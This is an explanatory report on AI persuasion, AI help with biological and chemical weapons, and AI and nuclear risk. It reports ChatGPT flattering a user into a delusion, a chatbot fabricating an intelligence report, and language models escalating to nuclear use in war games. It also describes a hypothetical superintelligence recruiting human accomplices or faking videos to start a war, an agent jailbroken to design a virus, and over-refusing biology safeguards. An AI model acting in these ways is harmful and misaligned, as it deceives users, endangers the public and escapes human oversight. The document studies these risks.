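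These models were no better at arguing than a good debater working at the same speed. People talk roughly four times as fast as the debaters typed, so the AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it might also be smaller against a persuader the listener already knows and trusts.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the listeners gave their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

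### From opinions to actions

It is harder to change what people do than what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI models asked British volunteers to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required them to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A chat of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

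The models that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Instructions to use facts had changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16 points. A mixture of methods, such as appealing to emotions and helping people plan when to act, added nearly 24 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

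AI has also beaten professional fundraisers. In their last experiment on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave volunteers a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. When the volunteers received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' conversations nor Claude's had a detectable effect on what they gave.

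All these actions are easy. In the petition experiments, volunteers could also raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, but the AI persuaded them to make only about two extra clicks, and much of that increase came from one petition. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can persuade people to do something that could get them fired.

### Attachment and delusions

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without the users' knowledge or consent. Their draft paper said the comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. The bots used invented life stories, including that of a trauma counsellor. After a public outcry the researchers did not publish the paper, so other scientists never properly checked the result. The result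 also may not apply to people who haven't asked for their minds to be changed.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o involved stronger feelings. OpenAI brought the model back after users protested in August 2025. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, users protested again, although the company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Customers also defend products that can't talk, and in 1985 they made Coca-Cola bring back its old recipe in less than three months, but many of GPT-4o's defenders said they were losing a friend.

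It is hard to say how common such attachment is, or whether chatbots cause it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heavy emotional attachment to it. A four-week study of 981 people by MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

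The most extreme cases involve delusions. The New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks of May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he wrote to government security agencies about it at ChatGPT's urging. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT kept saying yes. Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in those conversations, told him it was almost certainly untrue, which helped end the delusion.

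ChatGPT talked Brooks, who had no history of delusions, into acting on a false belief, which is a much bigger effect than any experiment has measured. But one case can't show how often this happens. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that doesn't show how often chatbots are the cause, because many of these users would have been ill without one. ChatGPT agreed too readily with what Brooks hoped was true, and as far as anyone can tell it was not steering him towards a goal of its own. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it led ChatGPT to flatter users, and said that training on users' ratings had probably contributed. A company can therefore make a chatbot harmfully persuasive by accident, by rewarding it for pleasing people.

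### Could a superintelligence talk people into serving it?

These results show that a machine can be more persuasive than a skilled human. Almost every model also did what the researchers asked. Chen and colleagues recorded only one refusal in thousands of political conversations, so safeguards would not have stopped an ordinary propagandist.

The experiments give less support to the idea that greater intelligence brings almost unlimited power to persuade. Debating champions and their elite rivals, with hours of preparation, moved people only 3.6 points more than ordinary workers with no preparation. If the trend in model size continued, even a millionfold increase in computing power would add less than 10 points. Both comparisons suggest that in a short chat about politics, the listener's existing opinions soon limit what more skill can achieve. But the projection from model size is weak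 evidence about superintelligence, which could have abilities that no larger version of a 2025 model would have and would not be limited to a short chat.

The experiments also differ from the situation that worries people. A volunteer who gives away 21 pence loses nothing else, but an engineer who hands over a company's passwords could lose her career and perhaps go to prison. Her employer has warned her about such requests, and her colleagues might notice. But it would hardly matter in her case if the change of opinion faded, because the AI would need her to act only once to get the passwords.

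Averages are also a poor guide to the most persuadable people. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's advice on every question, while others followed it on only one in ten. A system that needed accomplices could look for people who already sympathised with it, as the petition signers did with their causes, or for somebody like Brooks. Such sympathy can exist before an AI asks for anything, as it did among GPT-4o's defenders.

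In these experiments people usually heard only from the AI, but in real life a colleague, a newspaper or a second AI might contradict it, as Gemini did for Brooks. Researchers have barely tested how that changes the AI's influence. They have also barely tested the effect of long use. The longest conversations took minutes, while many people now talk to the same AI system every day for months. Repetition might strengthen its influence, or people might learn to discount what it tells them, as the quiz takers began to do after a few questions.

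## How much does AI help people make biological and chemical weapons?

People who want to kill many others may need an AI to teach them how. Researchers call such help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. In the largest public laboratory trial, the AI models of mid-2025 gave untrained people little uplift, if any. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic now treats its strongest ones as able to give significant help to someone with an ordinary science degree.

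### Motive and ability

Bill Joy, a computer scientist, warned in 2000 that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and secret information, while newer technologies would let small groups cause destruction without either. Amodei builds on this, arguing that killing on a large scale takes motive and ability, and that one person rarely has both. A disturbed loner can attack a school but can't release a plague. Someone able to release one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose.

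There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on Bruce Ivins, who worked in an army biodefence laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had its own chemists. Amodei says that none of these attackers used a contagious disease because even they could not make or obtain one, but this is less certain than he makes it sound. Ivins was a professional microbiologist, and someone willing to post anthrax to a few offices may not want an epidemic that could reach his own family.

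Amodei fears that AI will let people make biological weapons without the years of training this now takes. He worries less about AI revealing any single dangerous fact than about it patiently helping someone over weeks or months, as technical support staff help people who don't understand their computers. Only trained virologists can make such weapons now, and they hardly ever want to. With AI's help, a loner with no discipline could make them too.

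### The argument as a multiplication

We can write Amodei's argument as a simple product:

successful attacks = people with the motive × share of them able to act × chance that each attempt succeeds

Suppose that over the next ten years 10,000 people want to cause a deadly epidemic, one in 10,000 of them is able to try, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. That gives 0.05 successful attacks in ten years, or one every 200 years. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows how AI might change the result.

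| | Attempts in ten years | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| AI triples the chance of success | 1 | 15% | 0.15 |
| AI enables one in 100 of those with the motive to try | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| The same, but only one in 50 of those people sees it through | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |

The share of people able to act must be measured among those with the motive, not among the public. If one adult in 1,000 had the necessary training, we might expect ten trained people among the 10,000 with the motive. The example assumes only one, because trained people are less likely to want an epidemic. Amodei expects AI to remove this protection, and in the table, removing it matters far more than improving the odds for people who would have tried anyway.

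The last row of the table reflects what he considers the best objection to his own argument. Most people who commit such violence alone are disturbed and impulsive, and they may lack the patience for months of careful work. A disease might also infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. In the example, accounting for this objection lowers the expected number of attacks from one every two years to one a century.

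Amodei calls this flimsy protection, because the September 11 hijackers prepared for a long time and even an extremely rare motive has to arise only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he argues that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

The multiplication doesn't account for the police catching people. A hundred beginners would make more mistakes than one expert, and some would boast or buy something that made a supplier suspicious. After the first arrests, governments would presumably watch more closely, so the number of attempts would fall below 100.

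### Knowledge, materials and practical skill

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes knowledge, materials and equipment, and the practical skill to use them. AI can help most with the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but AI lets a novice find it faster and adapts it to their situation. Newer systems can also teach some practical skill by looking at a picture or video of an experiment and suggesting what went wrong. But AI can't supply regulated ingredients or manual dexterity.

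Aum Shinrikyo shows how much these obstacles mattered before AI. The cult had scientists and plenty of money, and the police left it alone for years. In Tokyo in 1993, it sprayed what it thought was deadly anthrax, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its sarin worked, but killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped.

AI could make more difference to biological attacks than to chemical ones. A poison doesn't multiply, so a large chemical attack requires large purchases, which suppliers and police may notice, and better advice doesn't reduce the quantity needed. A biological attacker can start with very little, so knowledge and skill account for more of the difficulty. Bengio and colleagues say that tests of chemical risk have received less attention than tests of biological risk. The shortage of alarming results in chemistry is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

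Noah Smith thinks Amodei doesn't go far enough. In Noahpinion, he imagines a teenager called Eric who is furious that a girl has rejected him and finds instructions online for getting round an AI agent's safeguards. Without learning any biology, Eric tells the agent to design a much deadlier form of Covid, find a laboratory to make it and have a sample posted to him. Smith wrote a more detailed version of the request but deleted it in case somebody used it.

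The scenario depends on two unlikely events. The agent has to design a virus that behaves as Eric wants, which no scientist can do reliably, and a laboratory has to make a live pandemic virus for a stranger without asking why. But Smith is right that an agent could make up for a lack of practical skill by hiring people who have it. Safety would then depend on whether those people check their customers.

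Some companies that make DNA to order for researchers don't screen orders well for dangerous sequences. When Amodei wrote his essay in early 2026, no US federal law required this screening. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A piece of DNA is a long way from a working virus, and further still from an epidemic, but screening that fails this often can't be what has prevented attacks so far.

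### Tests from 2022 to 2024

The first well-known demonstration came in 2022, when researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, took a program they used to steer new drugs away from toxicity and changed it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly poisonous, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. The ease of the change alarmed many people, but chemists have known about VX since the 1950s, and a shortage of poisonous molecules never kept people from making chemical weapons.

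Chatbots raised a different worry, since they could explain things to people with no training. RAND, an American research organisation, had small teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with chatbots and the internet and others with the internet alone. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI then gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks on making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but both increases could have been due to chance.

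Both organisations published these results in early 2024 and tested models from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Bengio and colleagues add that such studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers.

Researchers test people on harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, such as growing safe bacteria or making an ordinary medicine. Testing whether people can make a weapon might break the law or the treaties against these weapons, and the published results might help an attacker. Governments may know more, but much of what they know is secret.

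### The virology test and the precautions of 2025

In 2025 researchers tested AI models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, many with images, about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. This surprised people who had thought that such problems required years of lab work. But experts wrote the questions and supplied the relevant details in the correct technical language, and a beginner may not know which details matter.

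AI companies were also getting stronger results in their own studies with people. Bengio and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a model without the usual safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

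Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year with extra protections, including a second AI system that blocks answers related to biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after it set off one of the company's early warnings. None of the companies said it had proved that its model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI said they lacked definitive evidence but took precautions because they couldn't rule it out.

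### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks, from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

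The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The people with AI had more successes in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further before they failed. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

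Too few people completed the central tasks for the trial to answer the question. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete them. At the actual completion rates, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. It therefore did not prove AI useless, but it does make a very large effect unlikely for models of that date. The plausible range includes Amodei's doubling but not his tripling, though his figure was for different tasks.

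Models that beat experts on a test did little to help beginners, partly because they made mistakes that a beginner couldn't catch. They often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, so although people with AI placed their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40 percent never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for work that people learn by watching somebody do it.

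The volunteers had some advantages over a real attacker, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials and simplified some tasks. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and would have better models. Patience may matter as much as extra time or better models. Although the volunteers were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

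### Viruses designed by AI

Besides chatbots, scientists have built AI models that are trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text and can propose new sequences. In 2025 researchers used one to write the complete genetic code of new viruses. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first time AI had designed an entire genome.

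The viruses infect only bacteria and can't make a person ill. They also belong to one of the simplest and best understood families, and skilled scientists made them and could test hundreds of candidates. The experiment shows that AI can write a genome that works, but not that it could design a virus to spread among people or kill a chosen proportion of them, as Smith's teenager asks. Most of the tests are about known diseases, and diseases that have never existed would be a different danger.

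Less skilled people could use such models too, because some chatbots can now operate specialised biological software, so a person can ask for a design in ordinary English. The safeguards on this software are much weaker than those on the chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite one survey in which only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another, 23 percent of the best tools had high potential for misuse, and anybody could download and modify more than half of those for free. Most people who download them do useful research, on vaccines for example, and would lose a good deal if governments restricted the tools.

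### The models of 2026

Anthropic publishes a safety document, called a system card, with each new model. In it, Anthropic assesses whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. It also assesses whether the model could replace one of the few leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of either kind.

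Since 2025 Anthropic has assumed, as a precaution, that the answer to the first question is yes for its strongest models. On the second question, Anthropic still thought in June 2026 that Mythos 5 couldn't replace such a specialist, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. These attackers already have equipment and trained staff, so the obstacles that defeated the Boston volunteers would hinder them much less.

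Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, reports a test in which specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with a version that rarely refused. They rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Its value in chemistry is quite uncertain because so few chemists rated it and they disagreed. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

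The model's usefulness depended on who was using it. Reviewers thought the plans that specialists made with it were largely feasible. A group of Anthropic's research fellows, who had scientific training but were not weapons specialists, produced plans that were only marginally feasible. Some of the model's figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some doses were guesses. It was also too optimistic until challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others left them in their plans. The volunteers in Boston had the same difficulty a year earlier with much weaker models.

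Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the virology test, on which experts average 22 percent. Given the Boston trial, we can't infer from this score that a beginner using the model would outperform a virologist in a laboratory.

Trained people get much more out of these models. Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from a fictional engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three had general microbiologists, and all five had someone skilled at using AI. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The test involved only a handful of people and covered only plans on paper, but it suggests that AI can make up for much of the difference in expertise between a biologist and a specialist in the relevant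 field.

Anthropic ran similar exercises with Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Judges estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same plans without the model. But no team has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still bad at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 could not replace a leading specialist either. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company hasn't said what score would have changed its conclusion, and he doubts that its tests would give advance warning of a model that could replace one.

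Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the models it is judging. MCNAIR, an outside group, makes this point mildly in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which urges the company to commission independent assessments and run more tests with people.

### Public information and practical skill

Sceptics have long said that AI adds little because the information is already public. Amodei replies that this was never quite true, because some important steps and much of the practical know-how are not freely available, although the genetic codes of dangerous viruses are. He says that by the end of 2023 AI was supplying things that a search engine couldn't. The Boston trial supports the sceptics' view for beginners, at least up to mid-2025, because people with an ordinary internet connection did about as well as people with AI. The objection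 is weaker for experts, because a tool that does 15 days' work in two helps them even if every fact in their plan is public.

Other sceptics argue that the practical work is the hard part. The trial largely supports them too, since about 19 in 20 volunteers failed to complete the central tasks, with or without AI. But more than half of the volunteers who had only the internet managed to keep human cells alive, a skill that people usually learn from a colleague and that experts had expected beginners to struggle with. Hong and colleagues had overestimated this practical barrier and underestimated others, so it would be rash to rely on anyone's judgement of which barriers will last.

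Neither objection has much bearing on a future in which AI agents run laboratory equipment themselves. Researchers have already connected agents to such equipment for ordinary science. With an automated laboratory, an attacker would need less skill, but he would still have to get access to it and obtain the materials.

Kahn and Horowitz wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that it was uncertain whether the danger of AI helping unskilled people make such weapons was real or hypothetical. They compared AI to training more physicists, which could also help a country get these weapons. The comparison is a fair warning against treating everything that spreads knowledge as a threat.

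A physicist, however, trains for years among supervisors and colleagues who may notice if something is wrong. Few people who only want to kill would complete that training. Training more physicists therefore gives more people the ability to make weapons but leaves Amodei's protection mostly in place, while AI might not preserve it. Governments also restrict some education. Britain, for example, requires many foreign postgraduates to get security clearance before they study subjects that could help with weapons of mass destruction.

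### More attackers with the same weapons

AI multiplies the danger from a known weapon by increasing the number of people who could use it or their chance of success. It does not make the weapon deadlier or harder to defend against. In the invented example, the expected number of attacks rose from 0.05 to 5, but the harm from each attack stayed the same.

How much the death toll would rise with more attackers depends on the weapon. With chemical weapons, deaths would rise roughly in line with the number of successful attacks, and beginners would probably kill fewer people per attack than Aum Shinrikyo's chemists did. With a contagious disease, one successful attack might kill more people than all the others combined, so even a small increase in the number of capable people could matter. Several outbreaks at once would also be harder to contain than the same number spread over a century, because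 the same doctors and vaccines would have to cover all of them.

Having more potential attackers also makes them harder for governments to monitor. Governments can watch the fairly small number of people who work with dangerous organisms, but not everyone who uses a chatbot. AI companies can monitor their own users, at least to some extent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report describes five cases of biological research that could have served either peaceful or military purposes, and the company banned the accounts. The people involved were researchers. Five cases from one company are too few to show who the typical misuser is, and doing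 research that could help make a weapon doesn't prove that anyone intended to make one.

Safeguards that block dangerous requests also block honest ones. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests because it had been stopping too much harmless work, although virology and toxicology stayed off limits (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Biomedical organisations can apply to use a less restricted model (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Amodei says that for some models the system that detects weapons-related answers accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running them, and he worries that competitors will leave it out to save money. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, where nobody can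 see what they ask or ban their accounts.

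## How does AI change the danger of nuclear weapons?

AI does little to help anyone build a nuclear bomb, because the main obstacle is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It may matter more to leaders who already have nuclear weapons. In a crisis, they would rely on reports to decide whether to use those weapons, and AI is changing how many reports they get, how quickly they get them, and how far they can trust them.

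### Building a bomb

In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within about three years. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium. Making either requires a large industrial plant and special equipment whose sale governments try to control.

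AI could help an engineer run a plant that produces fissile material, help a smuggler disguise purchases, or help a thief manipulate somebody who guards the material. A superintelligence might find a cheaper way to enrich uranium, though someone would still have to build the machinery. This help would be more useful to a government with a secret programme than to a lone attacker. AI would hardly raise the share of people able to carry out a nuclear attack, which is one of the factors in Amodei's multiplication.

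States that already have nuclear weapons can use AI to improve them. In June 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration unveiled a nuclear weapons test vehicle that it had designed with AI, according to the OECD's *AI-Designed Nuclear Test Flight Vehicle Unveiled by Trump Administration* (2026). The project is meant to speed up weapons development in a country that already has thousands of warheads, and it doesn't give warheads to anyone else.

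### More information and less time

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Once officers had checked the warning, the president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. AI could give the president more time by checking the signals faster. But it could also produce more images, warnings and interpretations than anyone can absorb in those minutes.

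The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin think AI could cause a nuclear war even if people make every decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they explain that AI would only have to add to the pressure on people who already make bad judgments about nuclear war. It wouldn't have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

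One weakness in human judgment is what Slovic calls psychic numbing, where our feelings don't keep up with the number of victims. Another is that an urgent goal, such as saving troops, can distract people from larger consequences that are harder to imagine, such as famine after a nuclear war. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on nearly 3,000 Americans in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. The volunteers read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million.

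The volunteers did care about the extra deaths. When they saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent. But the share who supported one strike or the other rose to 40 percent, because killing 100,000 people looked moderate next to killing 2 million.

The experiment didn't involve AI, and it surveyed members of the public rather than a president with advisers. But the volunteers judged the casualty figures poorly even though the figures were clear, so more accurate information from AI wouldn't by itself lead to better decisions. The second result may matter more, because staff who use AI to draft a leader's options can produce many more of them, and adding a terrible option can make a less terrible one more attractive.

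### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American military used AI to choose targets on a large scale, reportedly for the first time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, reports that Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams sharing the work around the clock would each have had about 29 minutes per target.

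One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two main failures: the military missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and its computer systems didn't share information. Officials hope that AI will fix such gaps. Press reports citing US officials, described by Newsweek, also blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* from September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported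 in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because an old map and faulty databases had led planners to the wrong building. Nobody has shown that AI chose the school in Minab or that slower planners would have found the note. But outdated records and haste could both have contributed, because outdated records do more damage when people have less time to question each target. Requiring a human to approve each strike is a weak safeguard if that person has no time to check the target.

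### False reports

Another incident in the same war came closer to involving two nuclear powers. In the spring of 2026, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's story, Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the military began planning to intercept the ship. Troops were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying evidence and called off the operation.

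*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look as reliable as any other. Psychologists use the term "illusion of validity" for cases where people trust a judgement because the story is coherent, even if the evidence is thin. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists this illusion among four biases that can affect decisions about nuclear deterrence and that new technology may make worse.

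One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) goes further, saying the incident could have led to human extinction. That is an exaggeration, because even if China had protested or fired on the boarding party, as it might have, governments would have had to make several more decisions before a fight over a ship became a nuclear exchange. Biddle is more convincing when he complains that people worried about rogue AI have paid too little attention to an ordinary chatbot that an analyst trusted too much.

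False reports can also be deliberate. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Lin imagined AI contributing to nuclear escalation in three crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one during a NATO exercise in Europe. A third party could fake a video of a mobilisation or an order to attack. A superintelligence that wanted a nuclear war might find this easier than breaking into the computers that control the missiles, and it could choose the moment when leaders were most likely to believe the fake.

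The timing matters because an alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack is one in 100 each day, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be real. If faked or mistaken reports wrongly convince a leader that a crisis is that severe, the leader will therefore take a false alarm seriously.

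We don't know how an AI warning system would perform in a real crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that developers have mostly peacetime data, and that crisis data would look different. There are no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train or test such a system on.

### Stanislav Petrov

Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, because he thought the Americans wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered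 the false alarms.

Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Still, he used knowledge that wasn't in the satellite data, as people hope a human in the chain will do. Parke (2023), who heads a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, warned that using AI in nuclear systems makes it more likely that nobody will stop the launch next time.

However, a modern AI system could also be told that a real attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles. People under pressure sometimes make mistakes even when the computer is right. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

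Petrov also had good reason to distrust his equipment. An officer would find it much harder to disagree with an AI system that had been right for ten years and gave a fluent explanation of why this attack was small. To be a useful check, the officer would need separate evidence, as Petrov had from the radar, and enough time to examine it.

### Finding hidden missiles

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by accurately locating nuclear missiles. A state that can strike back after a nuclear attack has less need to fire first, which is the basis of mutual assured destruction. Russia, China and North Korea therefore keep some missiles on lorries, which can move and hide. AI can search satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted signals for these lorries far faster than human analysts. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that such searches, combined with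 accurate non-nuclear missiles, may allow an attacker to threaten the launchers without using nuclear weapons.

Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons would be extremely difficult. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, ten would survive on average, which is enough to destroy several cities. At 99 percent, only one would survive on average, but the attacker would still have just a 37 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99^100), assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks and could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. Sensors are much better now, but the defender can use AI too, for instance to work out which decoys would fool the attacker's software. Missile submarines are even harder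 to find than mobile launchers.

A country can't know how good a rival's AI is, so it might act on its fears long before the rival could find all of its nuclear weapons. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) argued that a system that seemed to see everything could convince a country that it was vulnerable to a disarming strike, and that the country would then do whatever it took to restore the balance. It might build more missiles or adopt a policy of launching as soon as it received a warning. That policy would make a false alarm like Petrov's far more dangerous. According to SIPRI, Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify arms races.

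These dangers can make each other worse. In a hypothetical example from Slovic and Lin, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving during a military exercise, and a worried official suspects an attack is coming. Every fact in the official's report could be true, but the owners may have moved the launchers only because they feared AI had found them.

### War games played by language models

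AI could make nuclear war more likely if officials ask it for advice in a crisis and the advice tends towards war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this tendency, in which eight copies of the same language model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. On each turn, a copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three starting scenarios, including one with no conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

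Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in pairs, each leading a rival nuclear superpower. Every turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

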